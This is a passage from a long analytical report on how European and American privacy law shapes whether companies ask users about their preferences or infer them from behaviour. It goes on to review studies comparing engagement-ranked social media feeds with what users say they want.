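For the same reason, a low opt-out rate wouldn't show that users are content with training. The rate would be more informative if the developer also showed a random group both options on one screen and reported how many refused. The difference between the two rates would give some idea of how many people the default had included against their wishes.

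Unlike a cookie banner, an assistant can also ask for permission in the middle of a conversation. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Axios that the more a system knows about someone, the "easier it will be to make escalating requests for private details". OpenAI had just announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. An assistant could suggest turning on such a feature when it would help with the user's current task. That might be the best time to ask, because the user can see what the data are for, but it is also when they are most likely to agree without thinking about later uses.

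Asking first would probably make the training data less representative. If people with medical or legal worries refused more often than others, a model trained on the remaining chats would learn less about what those people want from an answer. An opt-out default keeps more of these conversations in the data, but partly because some people who would refuse never find the setting.

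## How privacy law changes the cost of asking and of inferring

Privacy law partly determines whether a company may rely on an opt-out default or has to ask first. Some privacy rules make observing people more expensive or make the resulting data less useful. Others only require the company to request permission, and one request can cover years of data.

In the Lisbon example, a room booked without any past data was worth 8.4 to the traveller, and one booked using data from earlier trips was worth 9.6. A company that captures a tenth of the difference gains 0.12 per trip. Suppose the law requires the company to ask permission to use the earlier bookings, and each request loses it 0.2 in abandoned sessions, the same as a question about budget. If the traveller agrees and the permission covers ten trips, the loss averages 0.02 per trip, and the company still gains 0.10. If the company needs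 new permission for every trip, it loses 0.08 per trip overall, nearly as much as the 0.09 it would lose by asking about the budget.

So a permission rule gives this company little reason to ask people what they want unless permission expires quickly or very many people refuse. If each permission covers ten trips, requesting it is worthwhile unless more than five in six people refuse.

### Grounds for using data in Europe

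The GDPR lets a company use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Three of them matter most for feeds and assistants.

| Ground | What the company has to do | Who carries most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask, and get a free, specific and informed yes | Company and user, at each request |
| Contract | Show that it can't provide the service without the data | Company, if someone challenges it |
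| Legitimate interest | Tell people, weigh its interest against theirs and let them object | User, who has to notice and object |

The legal ground of *legitimate interest* allows companies to observe people without asking permission. In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the French regulator CNIL says it expects this to be the most common ground for developing AI. One reason it gives is that companies often find it hard to get consent from large numbers of people.

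A separate European law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a site stores or reads anything on someone's device, unless this is necessary for the service. That is why cookie banners exist. A booking site can keep a customer's past bookings on its own servers without a banner, though it still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

### What Meta could do without consent

In 2019 the German competition authority objected to how Meta linked people's Facebook accounts to data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. Meta challenged the decision, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in July 2023 (case C-252/21).

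The Court held that a contract justifies a data use only if that use is "objectively indispensable" to what the user signed up for. Being useful or mentioned in the contract isn't enough. The Court doubted that personalised content met this standard, since Meta could offer the social network without it, but left the decision to the German court. The National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary* asks what would count as indispensable if personalised content doesn't. By the same reasoning, an assistant needs the traveller's dates to book a room, but it would be hard to show that it needs ten years of past bookings when it could ask for a budget.

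The Court was also strict about legitimate interest. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), Meta had to tell users what interest it was pursuing, use only the data strictly necessary for it, and show that users' rights didn't outweigh it. Personalised advertising without consent failed this test, a finding that Fortune (2023) called the ruling's "real bombshell". The Court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could justify data use on Meta's scale.

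That left consent, which a dominant company can still obtain if it proves that people gave it freely. According to IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*, users must be able to refuse data uses the service doesn't need and still keep using it, and data from outside the network should have a separate consent request. Separate requests matter more than a general duty to ask, because they narrow what each permission covers.

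It is unclear whether the Court's comments extend to data that a company collects on its own service, a question Barczentewicz raises in *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case*. If the comments don't, a company that learns everything it needs from one large product avoids much of the extra expense.

### Ordinary facts that reveal sensitive ones

The GDPR gives special protection to data revealing health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other things. A company may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

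In 2022 the Court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive fact get the same protection as the fact itself, as Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required declarations naming an official's partner to be published online. The partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal the official's sexual orientation.

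The Meta ruling went further, holding that the protection applies even if what the data reveal about the person is false, and even if the company wasn't looking for it. Visiting a website can be enough to trigger the protection, even if the visitor types nothing. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and can't separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under the ban.

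An inbox can mix hotel bookings with sensitive messages, such as a clinic appointment or a receipt from a political party. A company that wants to learn about hotels from it would have to filter out the sensitive messages before using the rest, which makes observing more expensive, or get explicit consent, which means another permission request. A form that asks for dates, budget and number of beds avoids most of these problems because the company decides what the form collects.

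Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* concludes that almost any information could become sensitive once someone draws inferences from it. If regulators fully enforced that reading, companies might ask for explicit consent to everything, and people would click through those requests as they do cookie banners.

### Limits on reuse and storage

Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, a company has to state a specific purpose when it collects data and can't reuse the data for an incompatible one. This limit on reuse makes a log of hotel bookings worth less to the company, though no more expensive to record.

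The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, applied this to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepts that a developer may not know every future use of a model when training begins, but says regulators should still expect some detail, such as the type of model and what it is supposed to do. The EDPB also suggests asking whether a person's data will change only that person's service or improve the product for all customers. A traveller who lets an assistant see old bookings to find a better room may not expect those bookings to train a model that everyone uses.

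In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-446/21 that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted ads without any limit on time or distinction between types of data. The case concerned Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had received Facebook ads aimed at gay people although his profile didn't mention his sexual orientation. He had mentioned it at a public event, but the court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation from outside websites and apps.

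The Court based the limit on data minimisation, the principle that companies should use no more data than their purpose needs. This principle applies whatever legal ground a company relies on, so the ruling restricts observation even when users consent to it. The ruling doesn't set a fixed number of months, though, and companies may lose little in practice, since old logs seem to add little to search quality.

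### Paying to refuse

The Meta ruling said that people who refuse could get an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. In November 2023, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between accepting personalised ads and paying for Facebook and Instagram without ads. The subscription started at €9.99 a month, so refusing cost about €120 a year.

The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to get users' consent before combining their personal data across services. If a user refuses, the platform may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Act for not offering a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service to people who wanted to share less data.

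Meta had already added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024, after the period covered by the fine. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would change its offer again from January 2026, letting users choose between fully personalised ads and less personalised ads that require sharing less data.

These rules make refusing free and stop the company from asking repeatedly, so more people will probably refuse, leaving the company less data to infer from. But Meta can still show these users ads based on less data, so the law reduces its observation of them without ending it. The Act doesn't require Meta to ask people what they want to see.

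### Training AI without asking first

The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. The developer must still show that training requires the personal data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. That balance depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. A sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish what they expected, because regulators also have to consider the service, the setting in which people gave the data, and whether they knew it would be used this way.

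A developer can improve its case with safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with invented ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. The opt-out goes beyond the ordinary right to object, under which people give reasons related to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

The influence of one person's data is hard to remove from a trained model. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training. Users who want to object therefore have to learn about the plan to use their data and find the objection form before training starts.

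The first major test came in Cologne, where a German consumer association applied for an urgent ban on Meta's plan to train its AI on posts that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram. The Higher Regional Court refused in May 2025. It accepted Meta's legitimate interest, saw no less intrusive method that would work as well, and noted that users could object or make their posts private. It also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, because Meta wasn't linking one person's data across its services.

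This was a preliminary judgment about public posts. Private chats or click records would raise harder questions about what users expect. But the judgment showed that a court might accept an opt-out when a very large company trains on years of its users' material.

The consequences of breaking the rules can also be milder than they look. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then shows that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, though regulators can still punish the training. Anonymity is hard to prove, because the chance of extracting anyone's data from the model has to be insignificant.

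### What Europe may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. Its amendments to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules are still proposals as of December 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states agreed on their position in October. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027.

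The Commission wanted an article confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states had rejected the article. By September they had moved the idea to a recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding on its own. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that this gave businesses too little certainty. The October text made the provision an article again.

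People disagree about how much the article would change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, and that they would still have to weigh it against people's rights and let people object. On this reading, the article would mainly reduce companies' legal costs and risk. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, welcomes the greater certainty. *AI* (2026), from Schrems's organisation noyb, is much more critical. It expects companies to assume that their interest automatically outweighs people's rights, and argues that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. On either reading, the article would make it less expensive to train on observed behaviour but no easier to ask users what they want.

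A narrow exception would let sensitive data remain in training data if they got there incidentally, but the developer would have to delete any it found or, if that was impossible, keep them out of the model's answers. In May, Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported a draft that denied this exception to data from users' prompts. A limit like that would make chats harder to train on than web pages, because people tell chatbots so much about their health.

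The Commission wanted people to set their cookie choices once in the browser, and sites to respect them. The member states dropped this proposal after Germany and France had warned that it would harm European business. They would instead let sites do more without asking, such as counting their own visitors anonymously and measuring ads based only on the page's content. Where a site still needs consent, people could refuse with one click, and the site couldn't ask again for the same purpose for four months.

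The Commission's plan would have made questions about cookies easier to answer through a browser setting. The member states' plan drops that setting and allows some observation without asking. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a browser setting provides most of the benefit to users, so by that estimate the member states dropped the more valuable part. Countries would have two years to put the cookie rules into national law.

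### Inferences under American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and companies there can mostly observe people without asking. California's privacy act, the CCPA, imposes duties on companies after they have collected the information. It counts an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, note that the law can therefore regulate a chatbot's conclusion about a user as much as the user's own words.

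In one example, a user asks an assistant to find a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic to gluten. Under the CCPA, the user can ask to see and correct that conclusion. The right to delete is narrower because it covers information collected from the consumer and may not cover the company's own inferences.

These rights make inferring slightly more expensive, since a company has to store its conclusions in a form it can find, show and change. A chatbot that keeps notes in plain words can do this fairly easily, but it is harder for a model that represents someone's taste as a hundred numbers, because it isn't obvious how a person would correct one of them.

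California also took up the idea that the EU member states dropped. Businesses there must respect browser signals that opt people out of the sale or sharing of their data, and from January 2027 browsers must offer such a signal. The state's rules on automated decisions start to apply to businesses at the same time. When software largely replaces human judgement in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care, businesses must give notice, provide an explanation on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. Earlier drafts also covered behavioural advertising, but the final rules do not. They probably have little effect on an assistant that guesses which hotel someone would like.

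At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices. It can punish a company for breaking its promises, which gives companies a reason to promise little. In 2024 it warned that quietly loosening a privacy policy to use people's data for AI could be unlawful. The FTC can also make companies delete models, as it did in 2021 when it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from the photos of users the company had misled.

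CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents including their privacy policies. The inquiry covers much more than personal data and has not produced a rule about inferring preferences.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Most privacy laws regulate the data that go into an inference more closely than the inference itself. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that this leaves people poorly protected, because the inference is often what harms them. They cited European rulings that gave people only limited power to see or challenge assessments made about them.

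Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that guide important decisions although they are hard to check. Before using one, a company would have to explain

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the decision
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

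Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference and the decision that followed from it. Suppose a travel company guesses from someone's bookings that they are seriously ill, and uses this to set their insurance price. Under the proposal, the company would have to justify using the bookings at all, even if such guesses were usually right. This would make inferring more expensive, whatever permission the customer had given.

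One objection is that companies would have to reveal trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognised this obstacle, and the Court of Justice has since partly addressed it. In a 2025 case about automated credit scoring, it held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Another objection is that the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, so better enforcement might achieve as much as a new right. A third is that "acceptable" is vague, so a regulator and a company could agree on every fact about an inference and still disagree about whether anyone should draw it.

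The proposal also fits everyday preferences less well than credit or insurance. Guessing that a woman wants an airport hotel is hardly high-risk, so the company wouldn't have to justify it. Even if it had to, correctly predicting her seventh airport booking could pass the reliability test, whether or not she would endorse the choice.

### Whether consent rules favour large companies

Critics of consent rules often argue that the rules protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015), by James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, makes the theoretical case. People have to make roughly the same effort to give permission to a large company as to a small one, but the large company can use that permission for many services, while a new company with one product gets much less from it.

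Legal work also costs larger companies less per customer. If a legitimate interest assessment costs €100,000, a company with 10,000 customers pays €10 per customer, and one with 100 million pays a tenth of a cent.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, analytics and other tools. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

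In the study, the sites' consent requests did not account for the rise in concentration, contrary to the usual explanation. Fear of fines may have mattered more, if sites trusted large suppliers to help them avoid fines. Most of the increase had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

Weak rules can favour large companies too. Noyb argues that broadly permitting AI training with legitimate interest as the legal basis would mostly benefit companies that have collected data for decades, since few European firms have as much. An opt-out rule gives a start-up the same legal right as Google, but the start-up doesn't have Google's data.

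The details of a consent rule therefore matter a good deal. The Digital Markets Act reduces the large companies' advantage by requiring gatekeepers to get consent before they combine data, which their smaller rivals don't have to do under the Act.

### Answers are personal data too

Privacy law also applies to a company that asks people what they want. The traveller's answer about budget is personal data, so the company must have a legal ground for using it, protect it and show it to the traveller on request. The Meta ruling covered information that people typed into websites as well as records of their visits. A question about allergies collects health data, so in Europe the company generally needs explicit consent, and a long questionnaire may break the rule against collecting more data than the purpose requires.

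Asking still has some legal advantages. A user who is asked about their budget while booking a room can see what the answer is for, so the company can more easily show that the user expected that use. If the assistant can't book the room without the answer, the contract ground may cover it, and the company wouldn't need to ask for separate permission. These advantages disappear when the company wants to reuse the answer for advertising or training, because it then faces the same limits as it would with a log.

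The necessity test could also favour asking in a more direct way. A company relying on legitimate interest has to show that it couldn't reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means, and asking a question is often less intrusive than keeping years of records. A company that runs a video feed could argue that asking would be less effective because hardly anyone answers surveys. That argument is much weaker for a company whose travel assistant is already talking with the customer. None of these rulings decided whether a company must ask for a preference before inferring it, but regulators could use the test to raise the question.

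## Whether behaviour on feeds shows what people endorse

Few people answer surveys about a video feed, but inferring what users want from what they watch is a good substitute only if they mostly watch what they would endorse. Social media feeds are a good place to test this because platforms rank posts by predicted engagement and researchers can ask users about the same posts.

### A model of someone who keeps scrolling

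*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest actually hopes somebody will take it away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right.

Their model divides a user into two sides. The impulsive side, which they call system 1, reacts to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side, system 2, decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe the situation:

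- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective side while that side still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time.
- q, the content's "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective side still wants more.
- p, the content's "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side gains v̄ − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one loses the user W, the value of the time. Adding the two phases gives

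expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective side foresees this and the user stays away.

For example, let W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants ten items on average. The results depend on how moreish the content is:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
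| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As p rises to 0.9, the platform sees sessions nearly double in length, while the user loses nine-tenths of the value. When p is just above 0.91, the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

Longer sessions can also be better for the user. If the platform had kept p at 0 and raised q to about 0.947, the user would also have watched 19 items, but the session would have been worth 19. Session length alone doesn't show whether users get a value of 19 or 1.

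A platform can make this error even if it isn't greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how much they consume. It takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, so it shows them more of whatever lengthens sessions. A volunteer who wrote a browser tool to re-rank the feed from the user's past activity would make the same mistake. Replacing advertising with subscriptions therefore wouldn't be enough to fix a feed that relied only on consumption data.

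Engagement can also mislead when content keeps people interested for longer but gives them less value per item. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone who would have been better off with one short video. Engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Moreish content isn't always harmful, since the videos that hook people may also be the ones they value most.

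Asking a few users would help the platform learn what kind of content it has. In the example, suppose users say they wanted to watch ten items, and the logs record 19. The number of extra items, nine, equals p/(1 − p), so p must be 0.9. The platform could then rely less on engagement, without needing a survey answer about every video.

Kleinberg and colleagues make the debatable choice to treat the reflective side's view as what the person really wants, so their model gives no value to pleasure that only the impulsive side gets from a video. They also assume that people can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile. Someone who underestimated how long they would scroll might keep returning even at p = 0.95, watching 29 items and ending up 9 units worse off each time.

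### How a feed can fail people who choose well

People can also get too little from a feed without inner conflict. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model users who always pick the best option offered. The platform recommends two items at a time, and the user takes one or neither. In their main example, popular items are worth 1 on average to everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and (1 − f)/f to a small share f of fans. If one user in 100 is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that person.

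When fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always recommending two popular items, so it never finds out who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, the platform updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its initial value.

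If a platform values each future interaction at 99% of the one before it, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises the average value to users by 53.4%. If the platform gives no weight to future interactions, the policy reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises the average value to users by 29.3%.

The 53% is an average that hardly anyone would experience, because nearly all of it goes to the fans, while everyone else does slightly worse during the trial period. But the example shows a real weakness in engagement data, since a click counts the same whether the item was worth 1 or 99. The platform can recover some of what ordinary ranking misses without asking users anything, by offering a more varied choice and observing what they pick.

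### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

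Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. This roughly means that someone comparing a random tweet from each feed would prefer the algorithm's about 52% of the time. For political tweets, participants preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations, which corresponds to choosing its tweet about 55% of the time.

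Recency is a crude way to choose tweets, so an algorithm with a great deal of behavioural data should beat it easily. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's experiments, in which the algorithm did better by the company's own measure, increasing the time people spent on the site. But the extra time was poor evidence that people wanted the particular tweets they got, especially the political ones.

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The study compared the two feeds partly to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order.

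The study has some weaknesses. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they may have tired of answering questions about some twenty tweets. The comparison also captured single moments, so it can't show how a feed affects people over months. The algorithm had probably influenced which accounts participants followed, so the chronological feed wasn't entirely their own choice.

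### Likes, reposts and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed of X, formerly Twitter, with what people value in life. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and measured how important 19 basic values were to each of them, using a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that includes caring, tradition and hedonism. They used a language model to label each post with the values it expressed.

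The researchers then measured how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.302 for all posts by accounts the person followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But the correlation was −0.150 for the subset of these posts that X was more likely to promote into the main "For You" feed. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

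To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at how well people's own actions over the next 24 hours matched their values:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

These figures are evidence against treating all behaviour as a poor guide to what people value. Following, liking and reposting are behavioural signals too, and they fit people's stated values fairly well. They are also deliberate, which puts them closer to asking on the continuum that Jannach and colleagues described. However, people often reply to a post because they object to it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people who argue with posts are therefore shown more posts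 they disagree with.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table doesn't fully support this, since likes and reposts were far more common than replies and mostly went to posts that matched people's values.

The evidence about replies is also thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. A person's values also aren't the same as what they want from a feed, since someone who values caring most may still go to X for football scores.

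X may since have reduced the problem by changing how it weights replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirming that angry replies had been bringing people more "ragebait". Bier wrote that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X corrected a large error by interpreting behaviour differently, without asking users more questions.

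### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender based on what people would like to want. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used the answers to train models that predict both kinds of preference for an article from a person's reactions to other articles.

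In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants looked at posts about 42 articles and indicated which they would read now or save for later. The researchers then recommended one of ten further articles to each participant. They chose it at random for some participants, and for the rest they used a prediction of either the person's actual preferences or their ideal ones. The ideal version was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the actual version was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Both versions did better than random recommendations on every measure.

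For 2,504 people, the two models would have recommended different articles. These are their results, with ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

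Participants who didn't choose the recommended article had to read it anyway. This matters because people who choose an improving article are probably the most likely to benefit from it. The other results didn't differ significantly between participants who chose the article and those who didn't.

The ideal version got nearly a quarter fewer clicks, but people said they would pay 19% more a month for it. An advertising company would notice the lost clicks, while a subscription company might care more about what people would pay. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the difference in whether people would return was small.

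The experiment doesn't fully separate asking from observing, because the "actual" preferences were also answers to a question. Both models learned from what people said, and both relied on reactions to other articles when making recommendations to new people. In effect, Khambatta and colleagues used a few people's answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour, as Meta does for Reels. The same reactions could lead to a recommendation for an article about a scandal or one about finance, depending on which question the researchers had asked during training.

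It is also unclear whether people should always get the ideal article. They enjoyed it half a point less, which was a real loss even if they felt better off overall. Some may also have said that a finance article improved their lives because they thought it ought to. A stronger test would be to ask them again a month later and check whether they had used any of the tips.

### Hiding toxic posts

If people react to things they don't want, removing those things should reduce engagement without making people worse off. A ProMarket article by one of the researchers describes an experiment with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, some of the users had a browser extension that hid posts and comments if software predicted that at least two in ten people would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

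On Facebook, these users spent about 9% less time a day and saw and clicked on fewer ads. A combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Users spent some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit, and their own posts became less toxic. A platform that hid toxic posts would therefore lose some revenue, and other sites would get part of the benefit.

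The reduction in time spent on Facebook doesn't show whether people were better or worse off. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity. With more toxic posts, people were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Some of the toxic posts raised the amount, which suggests that people found them unpleasant to read, but the results were mixed. People may have clicked out of curiosity, and could have either liked or disliked what they found.

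Platforms can also reduce toxic content by changing how they rank posts. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, William Brady and colleagues gave each person one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement and the second by recency. The third demoted very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive discussion.

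Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

People on Bluesky enjoyed a feed more when it gave less weight to predicted engagement, whereas Khambatta and colleagues' participants enjoyed the "ideal" articles less. This may be because the Bluesky feed removed hostile posts by a small number of very active users, which few people miss, while the "ideal" articles left out stories many people like, such as a paternity scandal. Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment ran during an unusually tense period, so the effect might be smaller on other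 networks.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the platforms' evidence and found that ranking by engagement does bring people back. In an independent experiment in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement. If feeds mostly gave people things they regretted, one would expect more of them to leave.

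In the Kleinberg model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so retention is better evidence of value than session length. But a return visit shows only that the user expects the feed to be better than nothing. At p = 0.9, the user comes back for sessions worth 1, although the same platform could provide sessions worth 10. High retention therefore rules out the worst feeds in the model, but the platform can't use it to tell a mediocre feed from a very good one.

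Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithmic feed made people's political opinions more conservative. This makes it harder to judge a feed by what its users want later, because the feed may have partly shaped what they want. The problem affects surveys as much as behavioural data.

### Why answers can mislead as well

When people say what they want, they may be describing the person they would like to be. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this with Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but they hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with unreliable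 ones.

The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. This is a fairly loose test, because an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. Because they wanted to interview people with a gap, they excluded the four who showed none. The final sample of 20 is therefore useful for learning how people explain the gap, but it can't show how common it is.

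In the interviews, participants chose an imaginary user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. These feeds favoured trustworthy sources, and resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random feeds did. Designing for somebody else makes it easier to be honest, because participants don't have to defend their own habits. But it doesn't show what they want for themselves, since people may want an 18-year-old to read carefully checked news and still prefer gossip themselves.

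Ranking by people's answers could also narrow what they see. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant, based on whether the participant said they wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisan tweets came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, so people seem to dislike political hostility mainly when it is aimed at them.

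Kim and colleagues found no such narrowing. Their participants' feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did. However, the researchers had deliberately included both sides in the set of 15 posts, and nearly a third of the participants were political independents. In Milli and colleagues' study, the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets, and there may have been few polite ones from opponents to choose. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell greatly without people seeing more from their own side.

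People may still endorse a feed full of opinions they agree with after thinking about it carefully. A better measure of their preferences then wouldn't answer the objection, which is about the feed's effect on public life. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a frightening prospect, though he guessed that many people do care about seeing different views.

Neither clicks nor survey answers directly measure the preferences people endorse. A man might watch cooking clips every night but say in a survey that he wants economics lectures. On reflection, he may want to watch a little of both and get more sleep.

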